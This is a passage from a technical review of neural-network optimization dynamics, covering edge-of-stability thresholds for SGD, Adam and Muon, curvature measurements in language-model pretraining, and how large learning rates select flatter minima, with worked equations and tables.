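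Batches can also have different minima, which keeps SGD moving at any learning rate. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) illustrates this with parabolas that all have curvature 1 but different minima. SGD on these parabolas oscillates even at small learning rates but diverges only above η = 2. Oscillation alone is therefore poor evidence that the curvature has reached a stability limit.

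Andreyev and Beneventano separate the two causes by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch partway through training. If noise drives the oscillations, they get larger and quickly settle again. If curvature drives them, the run catapults away. To predict which will happen, they define batch sharpness:

average of g_BᵀH_B g_B / average of |g_B|²

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of one batch's loss, and both averages run over batches. This is the curvature that each batch's loss has along its own gradient, with larger gradients counting for more. On parabolas, a step leaves the loss of its own batch unchanged on average when batch sharpness equals 2/η, just as a full-batch step does when the curvature equals 2/η.

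In experiments on small image classifiers, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near it at every batch size tested, while the loss kept falling. The sharpness of the full-batch loss levelled off below 2/η, and the smaller the batch, the lower the plateau. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch caused a catapult only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Occasionally, a run of unusually sharp batches caused a catapult without a change in learning rate or batch size.

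### Why the full-batch sharpness settles lower

In the example with curvatures of 5 and 15, the full-batch sharpness is 10, but batch sharpness is 14 because the sharper batches also have larger gradients. When batch sharpness reaches 2/η, the full-batch sharpness is still 29% below that threshold.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives the gap in networks from self-stabilization. Recall that x is the displacement along the sharpest direction and y is the sharpness minus 2/η. Batch noise adds a random push to the swings:

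x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

where ζ is the noise in the gradient along that direction, with variance σ². The sharpness stops drifting when the average of x² equals 2α/β, as it does without noise. But the noise now adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step, so the swings have to shrink by the same amount to stay in balance. They shrink only if y is negative. For small gaps, equating the two effects gives

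sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

With the earlier values of η = 0.01, α = 50 and β = 10,000, a noise variance of 4 lowers the sharpness from 200 to 198. Batches a quarter of the size have about four times the variance, which lowers the sharpness to about 192. Noise helps hold it down, so the sharpness can stop rising before it reaches 2/η. The paper reports that the formula matches measured gaps in small image classifiers. This calculation assumes the noise is equally strong everywhere, but batches with different curvatures produce more noise as the swings grow.

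### Adam's threshold

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with large gradients take relatively small steps. Let P be the diagonal matrix of these square roots. The preconditioned Hessian is

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

and its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. If two parameters have curvatures of 100 and 1 and typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, both preconditioned curvatures are 10. Adam can therefore tolerate a direction that would make plain gradient descent diverge.

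The running average of the gradient raises the threshold too. At every step the average keeps a fraction β₁ of its old value, so gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel, leaving only (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of their size. At the usual β₁ = 0.9 that is one nineteenth, so the threshold rises from 2/η to 38/η. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives this threshold and, according to Cai and colleagues, reports that full-batch Adam trains at it. The 3.8/η quoted earlier for Polyak momentum is ten times smaller because that method adds up past gradients instead of averaging them.

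This threshold applies to a fixed P, but Adam updates P continually. If the gradients shrink, the running average of their squares also shrinks, and the preconditioned sharpness can cross the threshold even though the loss hasn't become sharper. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes sudden jumps in the loss to this effect, and its stability criterion predicted them accurately in a one-dimensional example.

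### Curvature in language models

Sharpness is hard to measure in large language models because the usual method relies on Hessian-vector products, and fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives they need. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) use a measure that needs only the loss. This measure, critical sharpness, is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a step along the optimizer's current update direction would raise the loss. To find that rate, they double or halve a guess until they have bracketed it, then narrow the bracket. The search usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

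For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It can therefore be well below the sharpness if most of the gradient lies along eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues. In a small network trained on the full batch, critical sharpness stayed almost constant while the sharpness rose, then jumped to the threshold.

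Kalra and colleagues trained small GPT-style models with AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). Weight decay of strength γ replaces 2/η in Adam's threshold with 2/η − γ, a tiny change at ordinary learning rates. The preconditioned sharpness fell as the learning rate rose during warm-up. It then stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, which was most of training, and rose again as the learning rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same course at slightly lower values. They then measured published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and report that progressive sharpening continues through its pre-training and the shorter training stage after it.

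Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, seem to find the opposite. They trained language models with 93 and 170 million parameters and tracked the largest eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. The sharpness was very low at initialization, rose sharply after the first update and then fell steeply. When they cut warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled near the end of warm-up. They conclude that pre-training moves from sharp regions to flatter ones, contrary to progressive sharpening, and that the learning rate must stay low until it reaches the flatter ones. Over part of the range they tested, a higher peak rate needed a proportionally longer warm-up.

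The two findings conflict less than their wording suggests. Zhou and colleagues saw the decline early in training, when Kalra and colleagues also saw the preconditioned sharpness fall. Sharpness often dips early in full-batch training too. Adam's threshold applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which can stay constant while the sharpness of the ordinary Hessian falls. The cause of the decline is less clear. If warm-up itself lowers the sharpness, as Damian and colleagues suggest, it may produce some of the flattening that it is meant to allow time for.

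### Testing for the edge by simulation

Cai and colleagues test whether a saved checkpoint is at the edge by simulating further training with each batch's loss replaced by its quadratic approximation. They hold the preconditioner fixed and run AdamW for 25 or 50 steps, then repeat this with the same sequence of batches at learning rates somewhat below and above the one used in training. They count a simulation as exploding if the parameters move further than a very large cutoff. The checkpoint counts as being at the edge if the lowest learning rate that makes the simulation explode is between 0.9 and 1.1 times the training rate.

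A quadratic model diverges at any learning rate in directions where the loss curves downwards, which would spoil this test. Cai and colleagues therefore estimated the most negative curvature and added just enough upward curvature in every direction to cancel it. Adam's running averages are also tiny for words that seldom appear in training, so the preconditioned curvature of these words can dominate the measurement. To reduce this effect, the team used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, about a sixth the size of GPT-2's, and excluded text containing the remaining rare tokens from the test.

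They trained GPT-style models with 43 to 787 million parameters in more than 100 runs and tested over 3,000 checkpoints. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at or slightly below the learning rate used in training and diverged slightly above it. They describe the edge as prevalent but not universal.

The peak learning rate makes a large difference. Each of the three larger models was trained at eight peak rates, from 0.0003 to 0.04, and tested at ten checkpoints during the constant stage of each run. In the table, "near the edge" means that the lowest exploding rate was 0.9 to 1.2 times the training rate, and "beyond it" means that the lowest exploding rate was less than 0.9 times the training rate.

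| Parameters | Sequences per batch | Highest peak rate in the lower group | Near the edge, lower group | Beyond it, higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 million | 512 | 0.01 | 51 of 60 checkpoints | 19 of 20 |
| 344 million | 1,024 | 0.005 | 43 of 50 | 26 of 30 |
| 787 million | 1,536 | 0.00125 | 29 of 30 | 44 of 50 |

At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate averaged only about a tenth of the rate in use. These runs didn't diverge, but they finished with a higher loss. Cai and colleagues associate training beyond the edge with rates well above the best one. Their largest model fits this poorly, because its best peak rate, 0.0025, was already in the group that was mostly beyond the edge. The near-edge range ends at lower rates in larger models, but batch size increased with model size, so the table can't separate the effects of the two.

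### When training leaves the edge

The edge also disappears when batches are small. With the 43-million-parameter model and batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, the critical rate stayed close to the training rate for most of the run. With 256 sequences, it was close only at the first few checkpoints, and from step 3,600 onwards no learning rate tested made the simulation explode. Cai and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

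Across five datasets, the estimated threshold batch size had a correlation of 0.95 with the critical batch size, which the paper defines as the largest batch whose final loss is within 0.3% of the best. Neither was consistently larger. With only five datasets, the correlation is suggestive at best.

The result for small batches seems to conflict with Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that batch sharpness stayed at 2/η at every batch size they tried. They studied plain SGD on image classifiers, which may explain some of the difference, but the two definitions can also place the edge at different learning rates. In the example with curvatures of 5 and 15, batch sharpness reaches 2/η at η = 0.143, while the mean squared distance starts to grow only at 0.16, or 1.12 times that rate. If a tenth of the batches have curvature 55 and the rest have 5, the ratio is 1.6, so a run at the edge by batch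 sharpness would be well below it by Cai and colleagues' definition. Their definition also has the advantage of reducing to the original one for full-batch training, whereas batch sharpness does so only if the gradient points along the sharpest direction.

Lowering the learning rate can also take a run away from the edge. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate of a small full-batch network by a third, its sharpness rose to the new threshold. Cai and colleagues cut the rate of the 43-million-parameter model abruptly, with mixed results:

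| Peak rate | Rate after the cut, as a share of the peak | Checkpoints back at the edge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.7 | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 0.7 | 7 of 36 |
| 0.0005 | 0.7 | none |
| 0.002 | 0.6, 0.45 or 0.3 | none |

After the cut to 0.6 of the peak, the median critical rate was 1.3 times the new rate. If the critical rate had not changed, the ratio would have been about 1.7. The curvature therefore probably rose, but not enough to reach the new threshold before training ended. After the cut to 0.3, 35 of the 41 later checkpoints did not explode at any tested rate.

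### Slight downward curvature throughout training

Cai and colleagues call their other finding the edge of convexity. At most of their checkpoints, the preconditioned loss curved downwards in some direction, but the strongest downward curvature was less than a tenth of the strongest upward curvature. Even this slight downward curvature makes the quadratic approximation diverge, while the training run stays bounded because the curvature of the true loss changes as the parameters move.

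Measuring this curvature on one batch would be misleading. The sharpest upward direction is nearly the same from batch to batch, but the most downward direction changes almost completely, and averaging over batches cancels much of the downward curvature. Cai and colleagues therefore used power iteration with a fresh batch at every step. In their experiments, the downward curvature persisted at every batch size and schedule. As the learning rate decayed, it fell from about 9% of the upward curvature to 3% or less.

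In these models, a quadratic approximation of the loss fails over long enough stretches even when the learning rate is far below the threshold. This finding complicates the usual account of the edge, in which the approximation works well until the sharpness reaches 2/η.

### Muon separates several thresholds

Muon is a newer optimizer for language models that treats each layer's gradient as a matrix. It keeps the matrix's directions but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so strong and weak directions get steps of equal size. When plain gradient descent on a parabola reaches ηλ = 2, the loss stops falling, each step exactly reverses the last, and small deviations stop shrinking. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, show that with Muon these changes need not happen together.

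Curvature under Muon can be measured in two ways. Generalized sharpness is the largest curvature along any update of the size Muon allows, divided by the sum of the gradient's singular values. Its threshold is 2/η. Effective curvature is the curvature along the step Muon actually takes, divided by the same sum. The expected loss stops falling when effective curvature reaches 2ρ/η, where ρ is the share of the possible descent that remains when a minibatch gradient replaces the full gradient. In full-batch training, ρ is 1.

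Chen and colleagues used Muon without its usual momentum in most of their runs. In a 130-million-parameter model trained at four peak learning rates, generalized sharpness approached 2/η during the constant stage. Effective curvature was much lower and reached its own limit of 2ρ/η earlier. Successive updates were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine between −0.05 and −0.03, whereas a two-cycle would give −1. With momentum added, successive updates mostly pointed the same way, with a median cosine of 0.71, but effective curvature still stayed near its limit. In runs with a billion parameters, effective curvature also stayed near its limit, and successive updates were only partly opposed.

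Effective curvature near 2ρ/η is limited evidence of an edge, because it means only that the average loss change per step is small compared with the descent a single step could achieve. Andreyev and Beneventano show that a similar ratio for SGD is about 2/η whenever the run oscillates, even if noise is the only cause. The generalized sharpness in the 130-million-parameter runs is therefore more informative.

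Chen and colleagues also doubled the learning rate partway through training the same model. At first, each step then raised the expected loss. Within 1,000 steps, the effective curvature had returned to its limit, and after the scheduled decay this run had a lower validation loss than the one that kept the original rate. As in full-batch training, a schedule can therefore be better even if some of its steps raise the loss in the short term.

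### Larger models and later training stages

Cai and colleagues' simulations stop at 787 million parameters, and even the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 is small by current standards. We can't tell from a frontier model's size alone whether it trains below, at or beyond the edge, because that also depends on the batch size, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. A model can also move between these regimes during a run. The final parameters come from the end of the schedule, when the learning rate is lowest and training is most likely to have left the edge.

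Fine-tuning can also raise a model's pre-training loss. Kalra and colleagues measure the curvature of that loss along the updates of a model that is learning mathematics, which gives the largest step the model can take before the loss rises. Mixing in more pre-training data allowed larger steps. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, improved when the steps exceeded this limit, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were better when they stayed below it.

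Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning differs further, because the model trains on its own outputs and a reward determines which of them to reinforce. The training data therefore change as the model does, and so does the loss. A researcher could freeze a set of outputs and apply Cai and colleagues' simulation to them, but the pre-training results don't show what the outcome would be. A low learning rate would raise the threshold and make the edge harder to reach, but large differences between batches could make training unstable at a lower average curvature. It is also unknown whether progressive sharpening continues when the loss keeps changing.

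## Which minimum does a large learning rate select?

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its data perfectly in infinitely many ways. Each of these solutions is a minimum of the training loss and a fixed point of gradient descent, so the loss alone can't distinguish them. A training method's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is called its implicit bias. The learning rate contributes to this bias because it determines which minima are stable.

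### What stability rules out

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, give the basic condition that full-batch gradient descent can settle only at minima whose sharpness is at most 2/η. The only exceptions are runs that reach a sharper minimum with no error left along the unstable directions. In the double well at η = 1.1, a run that starts at about 0.5766 jumps exactly onto the unstable minimum at 1 and stays there, but almost any nearby start misses it. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) accounts for such exceptions by defining a minimum as stable for SGD if training can end arbitrarily close to it from a set of starting points with positive volume.

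Wu and colleagues tested the condition on two small image classifiers, each trained on 1,000 images with squared error. One learned to classify clothing (FashionMNIST) and the other to tell aeroplanes from cars (CIFAR-10). The table gives the sharpness at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| η | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, clothing | Sharpness, aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
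| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Most runs ended just below the limit, although the condition allows any sharpness below it. The runs at larger learning rates found much flatter minima, but the runs at small learning rates didn't reach them. Wu and colleagues suggested that this may be because sharp minima are more numerous. Progressive sharpening, which Cohen and colleagues described three years later, explains the pattern more directly. The clothing classifier at η = 0.01 also fits this explanation, if its sharpness stopped rising before nearing the limit of 200.

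So the condition rules out some minima but doesn't determine which of the others a run reaches. A higher learning rate rules out more of them, and raising the rate can make a run leave a minimum it has already reached. Wu and colleagues trained the clothing classifier at η = 0.1 until it reached a minimum with sharpness 19.7. When they continued training from there at 0.3 and 0.5, where the sharpness limits are 6.7 and 4, both runs left the minimum.

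At the original learning rate, SGD also left the minimum when the batches contained only one or four examples. For small batches of B examples, Wu and colleagues derive a second limit of about √B/η on how much the curvature varies between examples. This variation was 45.2 at the minimum, above the limits of 10 for one example and 20 for four. SGD with batches of 100 stayed at a similar minimum on a version of the data with some random labels, because the variation there was 51.7 and the limit was 100.

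### A curve of minima

The two-weight network from earlier sections, with loss ½(xy − 1)², is simple enough to show what determines the choice among stable minima. Every point on the curve xy = 1 is a minimum. Let r = xy − 1 be the error and Δ = x² − y² the imbalance between the weights. One step of gradient descent is

x → x − ηry

y → y − ηrx

Squaring both updates gives

x² → x² − 2ηrxy + η²r²y²

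y² → y² − 2ηrxy + η²r²x²

The middle terms are the same, so subtracting the second line from the first leaves

Δ → (1 − η²r²)Δ

This rule is exact, and Hofmann uses it to work out where a run ends. Under gradient flow, only the terms proportional to η matter, and they cancel, so Δ keeps its starting value, which determines the solution. With finite steps, |Δ| shrinks at every step unless the error r is zero or so large that η|r| ≥ √2.

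The sharpness at a minimum also depends only on Δ. At a point on the curve, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero along the curve and an eigenvalue of x² + y² across it. Since (x² + y²)² = Δ² + 4x²y² and xy = 1, the sharpness is

√(Δ² + 4)

The flattest minimum with positive weights is x = y = 1, where the sharpness is 2. Minima with very unequal weights are sharp. Gradient descent is stable across the curve where the sharpness is below 2/η, which means

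|Δ| < (2/η)√(1 − η²)

At η = 0.5, this stable part extends to an imbalance of 3.46 on either side of the flattest minimum, but at η = 0.9 it extends only to 0.97. At η = 1 it has shrunk to the flattest minimum, which is exactly at the threshold, and for larger η no minimum is stable.

Here is where three runs end when they all start at x = 2 and y = 1, with an imbalance of 3.

| Method | Final imbalance | Final sharpness | Limit 2/η |
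|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 3 | 3.61 | none |
| η = 0.1 | 2.96 | 3.57 | 20 |
| η = 0.5 | 1.68 | 2.61 | 4 |

At η = 0.5, the minimum that gradient flow reaches is stable, but gradient descent ends at a flatter one. The error is 1 before the first step and −1 before the second, and each of these steps removes a quarter of the imbalance. After that the error is small and soon vanishes, so the imbalance stays at about 1.68. The final minimum therefore depends on the errors during training as well as on which minima are stable.

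### How far a burst of oscillation moves the run

A run that starts beside an unstable minimum goes through a single burst of self-stabilization. In this model the swings lower the sharpness by shrinking Δ, and the endpoint can be calculated.

Let λ be the sharpness at the minimum that has the current imbalance, and let ε = ηλ − 2, which is positive above the threshold. Hofmann averages over the alternating signs of the error and describes the size of the swings by α = 2η⁴r². Near η = 1, if t counts pairs of steps, the burst approximately follows

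dα/dt = 4α(ε − α)

dε/dt = −α(μ + 2ε)

where μ = 2(1 − η²)/η² measures how wide the stable part of the curve is. In the first equation, the swings grow as long as ε exceeds α. In the second, the swings push ε down. Dividing one equation by the other removes the time and gives a curve that each burst must follow. Since α is practically zero at both the start and the end, the two ends of the burst satisfy

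G(X_end) = G(X_start), with G(X) = (1 + 4X)/(1 + 2X)²

Here X = ε/μ is the scaled distance from the threshold. G equals 1 at the threshold and falls on both sides, reaching zero at X = −¼. Every unstable start therefore has exactly one matching end on the stable side. Solving for it gives

X_end = −X_start/(1 + 4X_start)

The table applies this to η = 0.9, where the threshold is 2.22.

| Starting X | Starting sharpness | Final X | Final sharpness |
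|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.25 | −0.042 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 2.33 | −0.111 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 2.74 | −0.2 | 2.12 |

A run that starts at X = 0.2 ends at X = −1/9, and its sharpness falls from about 2.33 to 2.16, well below the threshold. Runs that start from sharper minima end at flatter ones. A run that starts slightly above the threshold ends nearly as far below it, much as in the simpler catapult equations. Further increases in the starting sharpness lower the final sharpness by less and less, because X_end never falls below −¼. At η = 0.9 that limit corresponds to a sharpness of 2.09, so one burst can't reach the flattest minimum, which has a sharpness of 2.

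At learning rates below about 0.64, a strong enough burst can push the run to equal weights. The run then has no flatter minimum to move to, and it may diverge.

The law is a leading-order prediction that becomes more accurate as η approaches 1 with X held fixed. Hofmann also tested it farther from 1, at η = 0.6 with a starting imbalance of 3.2. The law predicts a final imbalance of 2.23, and direct simulation gives 2.15. The corresponding sharpness values are 2.99 and 2.94, both below the threshold of 3.33. The size of the small error that sets off the burst changes the endpoint only slightly, and its sign makes no difference to leading order.

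### Larger products of weights

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, prove a related result when x and y are vectors whose dot product has to equal a positive number m. The sharpness at a minimum is then |x|² + |y|². They show that gradient descent converges from almost every starting point (x₀, y₀) if

η ≤ 4/(|x₀|² + |y₀|² + 4m) and η ≤ 1/(3m)

For a very unbalanced start near a minimum, the first limit is almost 4 divided by the starting sharpness, or nearly twice the classical limit. The solution satisfies |x|² + |y|² ≤ 2/η, and therefore

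|x − y|² ≤ 2/η − 2m

This bound restates the stability condition in terms of the distance between the vectors. The harder part of the proof is showing that the run converges, since a run that starts beyond the threshold might have diverged or settled into a cycle.

The bound can be far from the actual result, and runs at large learning rates don't always end near the threshold 2/η. In one simulation, x and y had ten components each and starting lengths of 18 and 0.09, with m = 1 and η ≈ 0.0122. The bound on the final distance between the vectors was 12.7, but the distance fell from 18.0 to 0.015. The final sharpness was therefore about 2.0, the lowest possible, while 2/η was 164.

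Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, help explain when they do. They study chains of any number of weights whose product should equal 1. At each step, they consider the sharpness of the solution that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. With two weights, this sharpness is √(Δ² + 4), which falls whenever the imbalance Δ shrinks in size. In longer chains, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squares of any two weights, while gradient descent makes the weights more equal.

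Kreisler and colleagues prove that the sharpness of the gradient flow solution never rises during such a run, even though the loss and the ordinary sharpness may oscillate. The result requires that the gradient flow solution from the starting point is no sharper than 2√2/η, and that no gradient descent step from a point on the same gradient flow path makes the product of the weights negative or too large.

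A second theorem limits how far below the threshold the run can end. If the sharpness of the gradient flow solution has fallen to 1.9/η and the loss is at most 0.00005, the run converges and its final sharpness is at least 1.8/η. If the loss is still large when the sharpness of this solution crosses the threshold, the run can end at a much lower sharpness. The simulation by Wang and colleagues began with a sharpness of almost 4/η, outside the range of these theorems, and its large errors carried it to the flattest solution.

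The sharpness of the gradient flow solution is harder to track in a real network, because finding that solution means simulating the rest of training with tiny steps. Kreisler and colleagues computed it every 100 steps for several small image classifiers, using at most 1,000 images for the three main ones. It fell steadily to about 2/η, apart from an occasional slight rise early in training. The ordinary sharpness usually rose to 2/η, so the two met at the end of training.

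If the learning rate drops to a very small value partway through training, the run roughly follows gradient flow from there, and its final sharpness is about that of the solution gradient flow would reach from that point. Training longer at a high rate before the drop should therefore give a flatter result. This account is also consistent with Cohen and colleagues' observation that sharpness rises again after the learning rate is cut, because the solution ahead is still sharper than the current position. These experiments used squared error. The measure is not informative for cross-entropy on separable data, because the sharpness goes to zero as the loss does.

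### How quickly the run reaches a flat minimum

MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extend the picture to least-squares problems with more parameters than data, where the minima form a smooth surface instead of a curve. They split each step into a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the surface acts as gradient descent on the sharpness. The perpendicular part contains the oscillation. They find three regimes:

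- In the subcritical regime, the instability ends after a finite time, and the run converges exponentially to a minimum that isn't the flattest.
- In the critical regime, the instability never quite ends, and the run approaches the flattest minimum at a power-law rate, which is much slower.
- In the supercritical regime, the run converges exponentially to a two-cycle centred on the flattest minimum.

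For the network with two weights, these regimes correspond to η below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. At η = 1, Hofmann's averaged equations imply that the imbalance after t steps is about √(2/t), or about 0.014 after 10,000 steps. Just above η = 1, the imbalance shrinks exponentially, but the error never goes away. Only learning rates at which some instability remains guarantee the flattest minimum, and above the critical rate the run keeps oscillating around it.

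### When the preference for balance weakens

How strongly gradient descent prefers balanced weights also depends on the shape of the loss away from its minima. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares a family of losses whose minima all lie on the curve xy = 1. Losses with good regularity change gently away from the curve, and those with bad regularity change steeply.

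With good regularity, gradient descent at a large learning rate tends to balance the weights and end with a sharpness just below 2/η. Both effects are less common with bad regularity, but still occur from some starting points. The 2023 preprint of the same paper shows that the final sharpness with bad regularity is at most about 1/η. Below that value, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is positive, so the run approaches the minimum from one side at the end, without the oscillation that would shrink the imbalance. Steep slopes far from the minima probably contribute to this, because a learning rate small enough to prevent divergence on those slopes can be too small to make the minima unstable.

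In their experiments on neural networks, the choice of loss and activation function made a similar difference. Batch normalization restored the large-learning-rate effects in networks that had lost them. A large learning rate therefore doesn't produce the same bias in every architecture.

Having several outputs can also weaken the tendency towards balance. Hofmann studies a network that multiplies a list of first-layer weights x by one output weight y to produce a list of targets. Each step shrinks the imbalance |x|² − y² by the familiar factor 1 − η²|z|², where z is the list of errors, and then adds η² times the squared area of the parallelogram with sides x and z. This area is zero only when the errors point along x or directly against it, so a step can unbalance a balanced network if its errors point in another direction. When all the outputs have the same scale, the network still has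 a stable two-cycle that is aligned and balanced just above its threshold. When the scales differ, the long-run motion can remain unbalanced.

### Noise in the labels

Without noise, a run below the threshold stops becoming more balanced once its error has vanished. Hofmann shows that noisy labels keep the process going. Suppose the target for the network with two weights is 1 plus a fresh random number at every step, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If ρ is the difference between the output and the noisy target, the imbalance follows the same rule as before:

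Δ → (1 − η²ρ²)Δ

Even at a minimum of the noise-free loss, ρ is rarely zero. Close to the balanced solution, small noise makes the imbalance shrink on average by a fraction

η²σ²/(1 − η)

per step. At η = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, this is 0.125%, so the imbalance halves in about 550 steps. Near η = 1 the formula no longer applies, because it would give an infinite rate. Hofmann's approximation at η = 1 is 0.676σ per step, which halves the imbalance in about 20 steps when σ is 0.05.

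The stability condition allows any minimum in the stable part of the curve, but persistent label noise makes the run drift along this part towards the flattest minimum. Hofmann credits earlier work by Blanc and colleagues and by Damian and colleagues with showing the same drift at small learning rates. Minibatch noise doesn't always have this effect. If a network fits every example exactly, the gradient of every batch is zero, so the noise disappears at the minimum and the drift stops.

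### Choosing parameters or choosing functions

In the network with two weights, the learning rate affects which minimum gradient descent selects but not the function the network computes there. For any input u, the output is xyu, which equals u at every minimum. The weights x = 10 and y = 0.1 give a sharpness of about 100, while x = y = 1 gives 2, but the two networks have identical outputs on every input, including inputs outside the training set.

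The same is true of the vectors studied by Wang and colleagues and the longer chains studied by Kreisler and colleagues, because only the product of the weights affects the output. Similarly, multiplying all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, changes the sharpness but not the function. A fall in sharpness therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned a different function.

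The choice of parameters can still matter if training continues, because the same small change to a weight can have quite different effects on two networks that behaved identically before it. For an input of 1, increasing y by 0.01 raises the output from 1 to 1.01 in the balanced network, but from 1 to 1.1 in the unbalanced one.

The choice of minimum can also change the function the network learns. In Hofmann's network of one tanh unit and one output weight, the output for an input u is v·tanh(wu). Training it to output 1 for an input of 1 requires only v = 1/tanh(w), so the minima again form a curve, but here they give different outputs for other inputs. For an input of 0.5, the output is close to 0.5 if w is small and positive, and close to 1 if w is large.

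Every minimum with positive weights is unstable if its sharpness,

tanh²(w) + (1 − tanh²(w))²/tanh²(w)

exceeds 2/η. At η = 2.2 the limit is 0.91, which leaves only the minima with w between about 0.96 and 1.80. Their outputs for an input of 0.5 lie between 0.60 and 0.76. A small learning rate allows nearly the whole range from 0.5 to 1, so here a large learning rate restricts the function as well as the parameters. The stability condition is the same as for the product of two weights, but the minima it excludes now behave differently from those that remain.

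## When does the selected minimum become unpredictable?

The minimum a run selects depends on the errors it makes along the way. At moderate learning rates, a small change in the starting point changes those errors only slightly, so the run ends at nearly the same minimum. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar (2025) prove that just below the largest learning rate at which runs still converge, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can lead to a very different minimum.

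### The critical step size

Their main model has two weight vectors, u and v, whose dot product should equal a number y. The loss is ½(u·v − y)², so with one component per vector this is the two-weight network of the previous section. Let A = |u|² + |v|² at the start. For almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to a minimum if η is below

η* = the smaller of 1/|y| and 8 / (A + √(A² − 16y(u·v − y)))

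and fails to converge if η is above it. The limit 1/|y| applies because no minimum is stable at larger learning rates. The other limit depends on where the run starts.

For y = 1 and a start at u = v = 3, A is 18 and u·v − y is 8. The square root is √(324 − 128) = 14, so the critical step size is 8/32 = 0.25. This agrees with the double well, which describes the dynamics when the weights are equal. There, a run from 3 at η = 0.25 alternates between 3 and −3 forever. The sharpness at this start is 26, so the classical limit of 2 divided by the sharpness is only 0.077. The condition Wang and colleagues proved for the same model guarantees convergence for step sizes up to 0.18.

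Weights that start equal stay equal, so a run from u = v = 3 can end only at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which are equally flat. Runs that start with unequal weights have many more possible endpoints. The table shows runs from u = 4.2 and v = 0.6, where the critical step size is 0.2266 and gradient flow would reach a minimum with sharpness 17.4.

| η | Distance below critical | Steps on which the imbalance grows | Final sharpness | Limit 2/η |
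|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 0 | 16.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 1 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 7% | 1 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| 0.22 | 3% | 1 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.225 | 0.7% | 2 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.226 | 0.2% | 3 | 4.7 | 8.8 |

Raising η from 0.225 to 0.226 more than doubles the final sharpness, although both runs converge within about 20 steps.

### What lies next to the boundary

For a fixed η below 1/|y|, the starting points that converge fill an ellipsoid, apart from a set of zero volume. A start near the surface of this ellipsoid is one for which η is nearly critical. Liang and Montúfar prove that every ball around a point on the surface, however small, contains

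- starts that lead to a minimum of any chosen norm, from the smallest possible upwards;
- starts that lead to minima with as large an imbalance as one likes;
- starts that lead to the saddle at u = v = 0, where the gradient is zero but the loss isn't at a minimum.

Since the sharpness at a minimum is the squared norm, the same ball also contains starts that lead to every possible sharpness. Specifying the start more precisely doesn't narrow the range unless it shows that the start is some distance from the surface.

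They also measure how many different runs the map can produce. At a fixed resolution, they count the starting points whose runs differ visibly at some point in the first N steps. The exponential growth rate of this count is the topological entropy, and a positive value is a common sign of chaos. Here the entropy is at least log 3, so the count grows at least about as fast as 3ᴺ. They prove this growth on the surface of the ellipsoid, which has zero volume, so the bound alone doesn't show that typical runs are irregular. Runs that start inside the ellipsoid almost always converge, and their irregular motion is temporary.

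### How the map folds parameter space

Two numbers determine whether a run converges and how sharp its final minimum is. For y = 1, they can be the scaled error e = η(u·v − 1) and a measure of distance from the surface, D = 4 + ηe − η(|u|² + |v|²), which is zero on the surface and positive inside it. Rearranging Liang and Montúfar's equations gives the exact update

e → e(e² − 3 + D)

D → D(1 + ηe + e²)

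A run that starts on the surface stays there because D remains zero, and its error follows e → e³ − 3e. As e increases from −2 to 2, the next error rises from −2 to 2, falls back to −2 and rises to 2 again. The map therefore stretches the interval to three times its length and folds it back onto itself. If e = 2 cos θ, each step triples the angle θ, as in the double well at η = 2.

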